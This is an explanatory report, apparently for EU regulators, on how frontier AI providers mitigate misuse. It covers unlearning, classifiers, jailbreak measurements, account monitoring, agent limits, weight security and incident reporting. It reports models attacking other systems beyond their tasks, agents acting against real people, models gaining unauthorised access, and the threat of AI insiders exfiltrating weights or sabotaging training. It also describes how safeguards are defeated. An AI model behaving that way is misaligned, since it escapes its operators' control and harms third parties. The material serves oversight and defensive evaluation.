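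Most of the evidence suggests that current methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) compares three methods on 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions. The original model scored 65%. The experimenters then put a few of the original layers (the successive processing stages of the network) back into each unlearned model:

| Method | Score after unlearning | Best score with original layers restored |
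|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30% | 63%, with one layer |
| ELM | 24% | 64%, with two layers |
| SimNPO | 46% | 64%, with eight layers |

For RMU and ELM, almost the whole network could still support the old answers, and a small part was blocking them. An attacker would not normally have the original layers, but even without them, changing the RMU model's internal activity raised its score from 31% to 49%, and a similar change raised the ELM model's score from 24% to 39%. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives similar evidence for other material, with little change in the first two-thirds of the layers.

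Retraining can also bring the knowledge back, sometimes by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless examples restored the forgotten material when they shared only its sentence format, while examples on the same topic in a different format did not. A company that adapts an unlearned model for its own customers could therefore undo the mitigation without noticing.

Newer unlearning methods last longer when the model is retrained. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes a different way of updating the weights, which reduced recovery of the forgotten material for every unlearning method in the experiment. The best combination stayed close to a model that had never seen the material, although the retraining used only a tenth of the forgotten data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that slows recovery more than common ones do but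 still falls short of training without the data. Its test used facts about invented authors, so the method may not work as well on biology.

If Tarn has kept the original model, the AI Office can ask for scores from before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a serious attempt at retraining. The first two sets of scores can show that the model stopped giving the answers, but not that it no longer has the knowledge.

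### Making a model resist retraining

Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove. One method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until those attacks work less well. Another, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal activity. Both require extra computation, and the methods that withstand attacks longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

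Defences meant to resist tampering have performed poorly in outside tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result that other researchers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with special defences, and all five still ended above 0.74. An official should give little weight to a claim of tamper resistance that only the provider has tested.

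Circuit breaking works better when added to data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that it stopped models trained on filtered data from using the scientific abstracts, which filtering alone could not do. But every combination they tested failed when they both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

Even 10,000 steps of retraining is a modest obstacle in absolute terms, since it took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They argue that good data may be harder to obtain than computing power, because the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much the need for such data would hold back a real attacker. The effect also depends on the provider's scenarios, as a barrier that defeats Tarn's four undergraduates might delay a well-funded team by only a weekend. Resistance figures are therefore most useful when the provider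 translates steps into the time, money and expertise each kind of attacker would need.

### When the provider publishes the weights

Some providers let anyone download their model's weights. These open-weight models can run on other people's computers, where the provider can't enforce a filter, monitor use, close an account or recall a faulty version. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

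Suppose Tarn published its weights. Its filter would no longer count, and a capable group could retrain the model to stop refusing. In the worst case, every one of the 1,000 groups gets past the safeguards, and the estimate becomes:

1,000 × 100% × 0.1% = 1 expected event a year

To meet its limit of 0.01 events, even without a safety margin, Tarn would have to cut the model's contribution to each group's chance of success a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001 percentage points. Only mitigations that remove knowledge and survive retraining could do this. No published experiment has demonstrated a reduction close to this size, and multiple-choice scores don't translate into chances of building a weapon.

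Publishing weights still has important benefits. It lets researchers study and repair models they could never afford to train, and it keeps control of the technology from concentrating in a few companies. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, for example, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced ones. Openness also helps with verification, since officials and academics can test the exact file released without needing the provider's permission. EleutherAI argues that data filtering suits open-weight models particularly well, because a model that never learned dangerous material is of little help for misuse even with all its safeguards removed.

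Supporters can also point to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after testing how dangerous it could be made. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's High tier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests.

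The first finding is good evidence because the testers had OpenAI's own training tools and could probably do more than most attackers. The second depends on what competitors have already released, an approach Google DeepMind's framework also allows, so it reveals little about the total risk. Both findings reflect conditions in August 2025, but the weights will remain available as retraining methods and search tools improve. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

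The case for filtering is weaker for more capable models. O'Brien, the lead author of the 2025 experiment, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". On present evidence, filtering can support the release of a model that stays below a dangerous tier after determined retraining, but it does not justify publishing one that is clearly above that tier. A provider can release a model through its own service first and publish the weights later, which gives it time to find problems while it can still correct them.

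The AI Office also has to check early. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory does not have to provide its Model Report until it places the model on the market. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. With an open-weight model, thousands of people may have copies by then. The Commission could order Tarn to withdraw the model, but the order would not delete those copies.

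## Mitigations around the model in use

When a provider keeps its model on its own servers, the main safeguards around it are filters, account monitoring, and rules on who may use it.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose one of the four biology graduates in Tarn's scenario types a question into Tarn's app. Tarn's servers first check the account, including whether Tarn has suspended it, whether Tarn knows who owns it, and which functions the owner may use. The input filter then scores the question together with the earlier conversation. If the score is above a set threshold, the user gets a standard refusal and the model never receives the question. Otherwise the model either answers or refuses because of its training. An output filter scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence.

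Tarn logs the exchange and the scores. If a score is high, or one account collects several borderline scores, the case goes to a review queue, where an employee can clear the account, warn its owner or suspend it.

A filter usually checks one conversation at a time, while a reviewer can connect harmless-looking questions that a user has spread over several weeks. But by the time the reviewer acts, the user may already have the answers.

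### Training a filter and setting its threshold

A filter of this kind is a classifier, often a small language model fine-tuned only to score text for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains one. The team writes rules on what to block and what to allow, which it calls a constitution (a different document from the one that describes Claude's character). For chemical weapons, the rules block help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A helpful-only model then writes example requests and answers for both blocked and allowed content. The team translates and rewords these examples, adds simulated attacks and a large amount of ordinary harmless text, and trains the classifier on all of it. When a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new examples.

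This method produces a document that an official can read. If Tarn's risk scenario includes a type of help that Tarn's rules do not block, the filter probably has a gap there.

The classifier produces only a score, so the provider has to decide how high a score must be before the filter blocks anything. Suppose Tarn handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. With invented but plausible error rates, its options might look like this:

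| Threshold | Dangerous conversations missed per day | Harmless conversations blocked per day | Share of blocked conversations that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Lenient: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 10 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Even with the lenient filter, about 98% of blocks are mistakes because dangerous conversations are so rare. Tarn therefore can't treat a block as proof of bad intent.

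The overall rate of wrong blocks also doesn't show which users they affect. If 1% of Tarn's conversations are about biology and nearly all the wrong blocks fall on those, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks about 5% of harmless biology conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions. A technical report from GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommends that companies publish their rates of wrong blocks and break down their filters' performance by type of biological risk. Outside comparisons have also started to cover both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

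Anthropic's team first limited wrong refusals, for example by allowing the filter to add at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of longer conversations. It then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. This is a sensible way to build a product, but the share of missed attacks then depends on how many wrong refusals the provider will accept. A provider with a risk limit in its Framework also has to check that this share meets the limit, and an official should ask to see that check.

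### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

The main figures in the 2025 paper come from two different systems. The first was a prototype safeguard covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous requests in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of this testing, known as red-teaming, nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

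The later system, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. In automated tests it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The paper reports no human red-teaming of this version. When a provider cites both long red-teaming and a low refusal rate, an official should check that both results come from the same system.

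One tester seemed to have beaten the prototype. An investigation found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

The team also replayed a sample of the testers' requests against different combinations of safeguards. The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. The classifiers reduced it much further, to 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both. The 16% is probably low because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them through, so the ranking of the combinations matters more than the exact percentages.

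*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the prototype. The new system guards against the same four types of weapon and scores each answer in the context of the question. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The probe takes very little compute because the model has to produce that activity anyway. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than two similar classifiers would. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

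The paper compares four designs. It defines a serious weakness as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with the answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
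| One classifier that scores question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, stronger one if needed | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing. There is weaker evidence that the final design is also harder to beat, because testers found so few weaknesses in any of the designs. If the final design had the same rate of weaknesses as the 2025 design, testers would be expected to find about four in 198,000 attempts. Assuming the attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The refusal rate has also improved less than the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, since the paper's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

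No tester found a way to get all eight answers from the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The bounty programme had the same result for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on who the testers are.

Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Two attacks that worked on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. In Tarn's calculation, this would lower the added chance of success for groups that get past the filter. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so Tarn should not include this reduction without measuring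 it.

### How long experts need to get past the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. In two tests on biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak one leading system, but more than seven hours and a new method to jailbreak another released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

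A fortyfold increase is real progress, but it compares two selected systems in one of the best-defended fields. The institute found much less improvement for some other systems and other kinds of misuse. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them. The measure also covers only the time needed to find an attack method, and someone who copies a published one may need only a few minutes.

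Cyber safeguards seem to be weaker. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked after OpenAI updated them. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had much more access than ordinary users, so these times are not directly comparable with the time an outside attacker would need. One likely reason for the weaker cyber safeguards is that attackers and defenders ask for much the same help, which makes it harder to block one without the other.

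The cost of breaking a model's safeguards can be compared across companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It stresses that this does not certify these models as secure, because it tested only a selection of attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill. A bad result is more informative. If a $58 attack works on a model but not on its competitors, the provider will find it hard to argue that its safeguards are "sufficiently robust", as Measure 5.1 requires.

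Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026 it listed 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. Whether an attacker gets that many tries depends on how the provider responds to repeated failures.

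### Account monitoring

In the earlier example of a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests, 100 attempts gave about a 63% chance of success. If Tarn suspends an account after its third blocked request, the chance falls to about 3%. But someone who can open 20 accounts gets 60 attempts, which raises the chance to about 45%. The effectiveness of suspension therefore depends on how well Tarn's checks stop people from returning under another name.

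Tarn's filter also needs human reviewers. With the lenient threshold, it blocks about 5,090 conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless. Checking them all takes about 50 reviewers if each can handle 100 cases a day. Automatic suspension would be cheaper, but it would lock out many biologists. An official can learn a lot from the size of the review team, its backlog, and the share of suspensions that Tarn reverses on appeal.

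Monitoring is harder when users reach the model through another company's product. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists "API safety identifiers" among the safeguards OpenAI used for GPT-5, along with real-time classifiers and action against accounts. A company that builds on the model attaches such an identifier, a code for the individual user, to each request. The provider can then block one person without cutting off the company's other customers.

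The same comparison criticises Anthropic's deployment standard for naming broad outcomes, such as monitoring and rapid remediation, without measurable procedures. For Tarn, a measurable procedure would state how many flags send an account to review and how soon someone must look at it. Connecting conversations reduces privacy, because Tarn has to store them. If Tarn lets business customers opt out of storage, it loses much of this safeguard for their users.

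### Staged and vetted access

A provider can also restrict who gets the riskiest functions. With vetted access, it checks who users are and why they need a function. With staged access, it starts with a small group and admits more people as monitoring shows how users use the model. Measure 5.1 lists both as examples of safety mitigations.

Vetting can ease the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking legitimate ones. If Tarn gives verified virologists a looser filter, it can use a stricter one for everyone else. But approved users may sell their accounts, have them stolen, or intend harm themselves. *Towards a Common Standard* therefore recommends that companies add other oversight when they relax restrictions for vetted researchers. It also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since a good result for Tarn's public app is not evidence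 that the virologists' version is safe.

Companies and governments used such restrictions in 2026 for models with strong cyber abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that a US government directive on 12 June barred non-US citizens from using Claude Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model, reportedly because Amazon had found a way to make Fable search for security weaknesses despite safeguards meant to prevent this. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 30 June with a new system that, according to the company, detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy.

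The suspension shows that a provider can restrict access only on the basis of facts it has checked. If Tarn promises in its Framework to limit a function to qualified researchers, an official should ask what Tarn knows about each user, how many applicants it has rejected, and what accuracy it has measured for any new detection system.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that summer as well. It treated all three versions of the model as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapted the safeguards to what each version could do. An official who examines one version's safeguards therefore can't assume the others have the same ones.

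### Monitoring after release

Some weaknesses appear only once many people are using a model. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include rewards for reporting flaws, user feedback, searches of public forums, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories that also run products built on the model must monitor it there too.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Measure 3.5 helps a little by forbidding retaliation against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, but it appears to protect only evaluators to whom a provider has given access, not outsiders who come across a weakness.

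Providers also need to decide which flaws are urgent. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale modelled on the one for software flaws. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. With such a scale, Tarn could name the grade at which the justification in its Model Report no longer holds. An official could then compare the dates on which Tarn learned of each serious flaw, fixed it, and tested the fix.

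### Tools for downstream companies

Suppose a company builds a study app on Tarn's API. The app's requests pass through Tarn's servers, so Tarn can run a filter on them. But Tarn does not know who the students are or what the app does with the answers. Measure 5.1 therefore mentions giving other companies tools to reduce the risk themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that classifiers and user monitoring may suit these companies as well. Tarn could supply user identifiers, a contact for urgent reports, and a filter that the company can adjust for students.

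Offering tools to customers is weak evidence of safety, because customers may not use them. An official should ask whether the tools are on by default, what share of traffic they cover, and whether Tarn has ever cut off a customer for disabling them. If a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, Tarn may have to rely on a contract to keep even the basic filter in place.

### Limits on agents

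An agent can send messages, run programs and spend money, and actions that are each ordinary can together cause serious harm. Providers and their customers therefore also limit what an agent can do. These limits work regardless of the model's values, which nobody can yet verify.

**Limited permissions** give an agent access only to the files, tools and accounts its task requires. For example, an agent that sorts invoices can read them but not pay them. The agent can still do harm within its permissions, and customers may widen those permissions for convenience.

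**Isolated environments** keep the agent on a machine with no connection to other systems, or with connections only to approved ones. Isolation works best for tasks like writing and testing code, and less well for tasks like booking travel, where the agent has to connect to outside systems.

**Human approval** makes the agent wait for a person's permission before it does something consequential, such as transferring money or deleting data. If it asks 200 times a day, people will soon approve without reading, so fewer requests can improve control. If the approval log shows that a reviewer takes two seconds per request and has never refused one, the reviewer is probably not checking them.

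**Shut-off** has to stop the agent and any copies or helpers it has started, and cancel its passwords and access keys. The agent must not have access to the shut-off controls. The provider also needs a plan for half-finished work, since stopping an agent in the middle of a database change could itself cause damage. A timed drill gives a regulator better evidence that shut-off works than a written description does.

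Even specialists have had to tighten such limits. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of its work, AISI tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of every test, and redesigned the tests and their environments. It had originally allowed internet access to match what a real attacker would have, so tighter containment risked making the tests less realistic.

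Filters can cover an agent's actions as well as its words. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt. In simulated tests, the model went beyond its task to attack other systems more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. The tests did not measure how many of those attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

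Companies also commonly use a second model to check an agent's actions and written reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

Responsibility is harder to assign for agents than for chatbots. The model's provider, the company that builds the agent and the company that uses it each control some of the limits, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between them. An official can ask Tarn for everything about an agent that Tarn sells itself, but if a customer built the agent, Tarn may know only the default settings.

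### Matching risks to mitigations

The table combines these safeguards with the ones built into the model. The first four rows cover the systemic risks specified in the Code, and the last two cover ways that any of those risks can escape the provider's control.

| Risk or route | Suitable mitigations | What they leave uncovered | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Training-data filtering, refusal training, input and output filters, account monitoring, vetted access for researchers | New jailbreaks; dangerous projects split into harmless-looking questions; several accounts per person | Filter rules and thresholds; missed attacks and wrong blocks for each access route; red-teaming results for the current version; review backlog |
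| Cyber offence | Staged and vetted access, filters, monitoring for patterns of attack | Attacks that look like legitimate security work; stolen or misused approved accounts | Vetting criteria and rejected applications; checks on approved users; expert time needed for a jailbreak; dates of reports and fixes |
| Harmful manipulation | Monitoring for coordinated accounts, limits on bulk automated use, refusal training | Messages that are harmless one by one; text that users spread elsewhere | Detection rules; campaigns found and accounts closed; tests with simulated campaigns |
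| Loss of control | Limited permissions, isolation, human approval, shut-off, monitoring by a second model, training in values | Harm within the agent's permissions; behaviour the monitor misses; limits that customers loosen | Default permissions; results with safeguards on and off; approval logs; a timed shut-off drill |
| Use through another company's product | The provider's own filters, user identifiers, tools for customers, contract terms | Tools that customers switch off; users the provider cannot identify | Share of traffic covered; settings for each customer; contracts; records of action against customers |
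| Published or stolen weights | Training-data filtering and staged release for published weights; protection against theft for private ones | Everything that filters, monitoring and access rules would have stopped; copies that nobody can recall | Test scores after determined retraining by outsiders; the reasons for publishing; security records |

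## Security and internal organisation

A thief who copied Tarn's weights would have the model without its filter, account checks and access rules, much as if Tarn had published it. The Code therefore sets out how providers must protect their models, and it also sets requirements for their internal organisation. Auditors have examined computer security and internal responsibilities in other industries for decades, so officials don't need to invent new methods for this part.

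### Which attackers the provider must plan for

Under Measure 6.1, a provider sets a Security Goal, in which it specifies the attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover at least outsiders and insiders. The Code (Future of Life Institute edition) describes the baseline outsider as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This attacker already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

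Insiders include disgruntled employees and spies who have got themselves hired. They also include AI models, which might copy their own weights to another machine or sabotage the training of a successor.

The provider must also include in its Security Goal any other attackers it expects, given what its model can do. The Code doesn't specify when these must include a foreign state. Tarn's model could help someone make a biological weapon, so if Tarn's Security Goal covers only the baseline attackers, an official should ask why.

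A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. But a model can be weaker than a public one overall and still be stronger in biology, so an official should ask for a comparison on the specific risk being assessed.

### Checking the controls

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the security measures that providers must take or replace with equivalent ones. An auditor can check most of them against records that the provider's systems already produce.

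| Control in Appendix 4 | Evidence an auditor can take | How it can look right and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A register of every device and location that stores weights | The register, compared with a scan of the company's storage | A researcher made a copy for an experiment and never registered it |
| Encryption in storage and transit, with decryption only into temporary memory | Configuration records, logs of who used the keys, inspection of some live machines | An engineer saved a decrypted copy while fixing a fault |
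| Access only for authorised people and software, with a check at least every six months | The list of accounts with access, compared with the current staff list; approvals for a sample of accounts | Managers renew every account without looking |
| Background checks and training against insider threats; isolation of the models themselves | Personnel records for a sample of staff; attempts to break out of the isolated environment | The company checked its employees but not its contractors |
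| Security reviews, simulated attacks and a team that responds to alerts | Full test reports, the limits placed on testers, the dates of repairs | The company kept the testers away from the servers with the weights |

Interviews help a regulator compare these records with daily practice. The head of security will probably describe the official procedure for copying weights, but an engineer who had to fix a broken server at night may describe a different one.

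Sampling works well for finding common failures. If 2% of the accounts with access lack a proper approval, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. But sampling is likely to miss a single fatal gap. If one machine in 10,000 has an unregistered copy of the weights, an auditor who inspects 100 machines has a 1% chance of finding it. The auditor therefore also needs a scan of all storage and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

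*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. A penetration test that covers only attacks over the internet gives no evidence about protection against bribery, so the auditor should check the test's scope before reading its result.

The Code requires outside security reviews only if a provider's internal expertise is inadequate, and "as appropriate" to the risk. If Tarn has had no outside review, an official should ask how it established that its own team had enough expertise. Where outside reports exist, Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include them in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

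### RAND's security levels

RAND also set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside reviews |
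| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through software that makes copying difficult, elite outside testers, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

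The attackers in the Code's baseline correspond roughly to RAND's SL3. At SL4, RAND also calls for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model runs. The Code's Appendix 4 already includes this "as appropriate". RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Companies generally don't claim a RAND level in public. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, says these levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives an outside estimate that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, which would meet the Code's baseline but would not stop a well-resourced state. Officials can ask for better evidence, because Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to explain how the provider's security meets its goal and how far it follows guidance such as RAND's.

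Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security and misuse safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. The "3" refers to Anthropic's own scale and is not a claim to have reached RAND's SL3. However, according to GovAI, Anthropic stopped promising in February 2026 to adopt certain mitigations unilaterally, including a RAND security level.

Even excellent protection of weights leaves other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass one on in a short conversation. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, a breach that a register of weight copies would not have helped prevent.

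### Who is responsible for the risk

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps and checks them. This person must not also run research or products.
- **Oversight:** a board committee or an independent body supervises the whole arrangement.
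- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or that body whether the arrangement works.

A provider that follows this structure counts as meeting the measure, but it may choose another that suits it. Small companies can use a simpler version.

An organisation chart shows that the roles exist. To check whether they affect release decisions, an auditor can trace who saw the filter's test results for each of Tarn's last five releases, who objected, and what happened next. If the risk officer always received the results the evening before launch, the separation of duties was mostly a formality. Measure 8.2 also requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for these roles, so the auditor can compare what the risk team asked for with what it received.

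The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the published frameworks of five leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. Without clear decision authority, an auditor also has no rule to compare the actual decisions with.

In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside management, to request external review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. The Trust may have seen no need for one, but until it requests a review, nobody can observe how the company responds.

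Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions in the same report. The model found that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise one of the risk ratings. It also judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Although a company's own model is not an independent reviewer, the exercise suggests that an auditor could learn a lot from the messages behind a report. They could show, for example, whether staff feel able to challenge a decision, which is a sign of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3.

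### Staff who report problems

Measure 8.3 lists other signs: staff know how to raise concerns, they use internal reporting channels, and the company does not retaliate against anyone who takes well-founded information to the authorities. These are examples, and the Code leaves binding whistleblower protection to other EU law.

An auditor can run an anonymous survey, follow a sample of internal reports to their outcome, and check what later happened to the careers of the people who filed them. The number of reports alone is hard to interpret. If Tarn's staff filed none last year, they may have had nothing to report or been afraid to file one.

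Staff can also go directly to the AI Office. Its reporting tool opened at the end of November 2025 and accepts reports from employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that legal protection would apply only from August 2026, so people who used the tool in its first months risked retaliation from their employers.

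Companies that build on a provider's model have a separate complaints channel, for which the European Commission requires names and contact details. Both channels can tell the AI Office about things that the provider left out of its documents or never noticed. For example, an engineer could report an unregistered copy of the weights that an inspection of 100 sampled machines might miss.

### Reporting serious incidents

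The Code turns the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into deadlines. They apply when a model has directly or indirectly led to one of these harms, or when the provider suspects with reasonable likelihood that it has.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
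| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. While the incident is unresolved, the provider sends updates at least every four weeks. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days of the resolution. The provider must keep the records for at least five years.

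Dates are easy to check, but the deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that monitors its models badly can report long after the event and still meet every deadline. The auditor should compare the incident log with customer complaints, security alerts and staff messages, and look for the first moment when someone could have noticed. The auditor can also run a drill by sending Tarn an invented incident on a Friday evening and measuring how long it takes to reach the person who would have to notify the AI Office.

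Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how late that moment can come. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. The blogger Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed the incidents only during a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The review covered 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked whether Anthropic could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

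The deadlines also don't cover near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A provider may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, but the only time limit is "a reasonable amount of time".

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic also provides the clearest example of a documented safeguard that was not applied everywhere it was needed. In May 2025, the company introduced filters against biological weapons and published a report on them. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the filters did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

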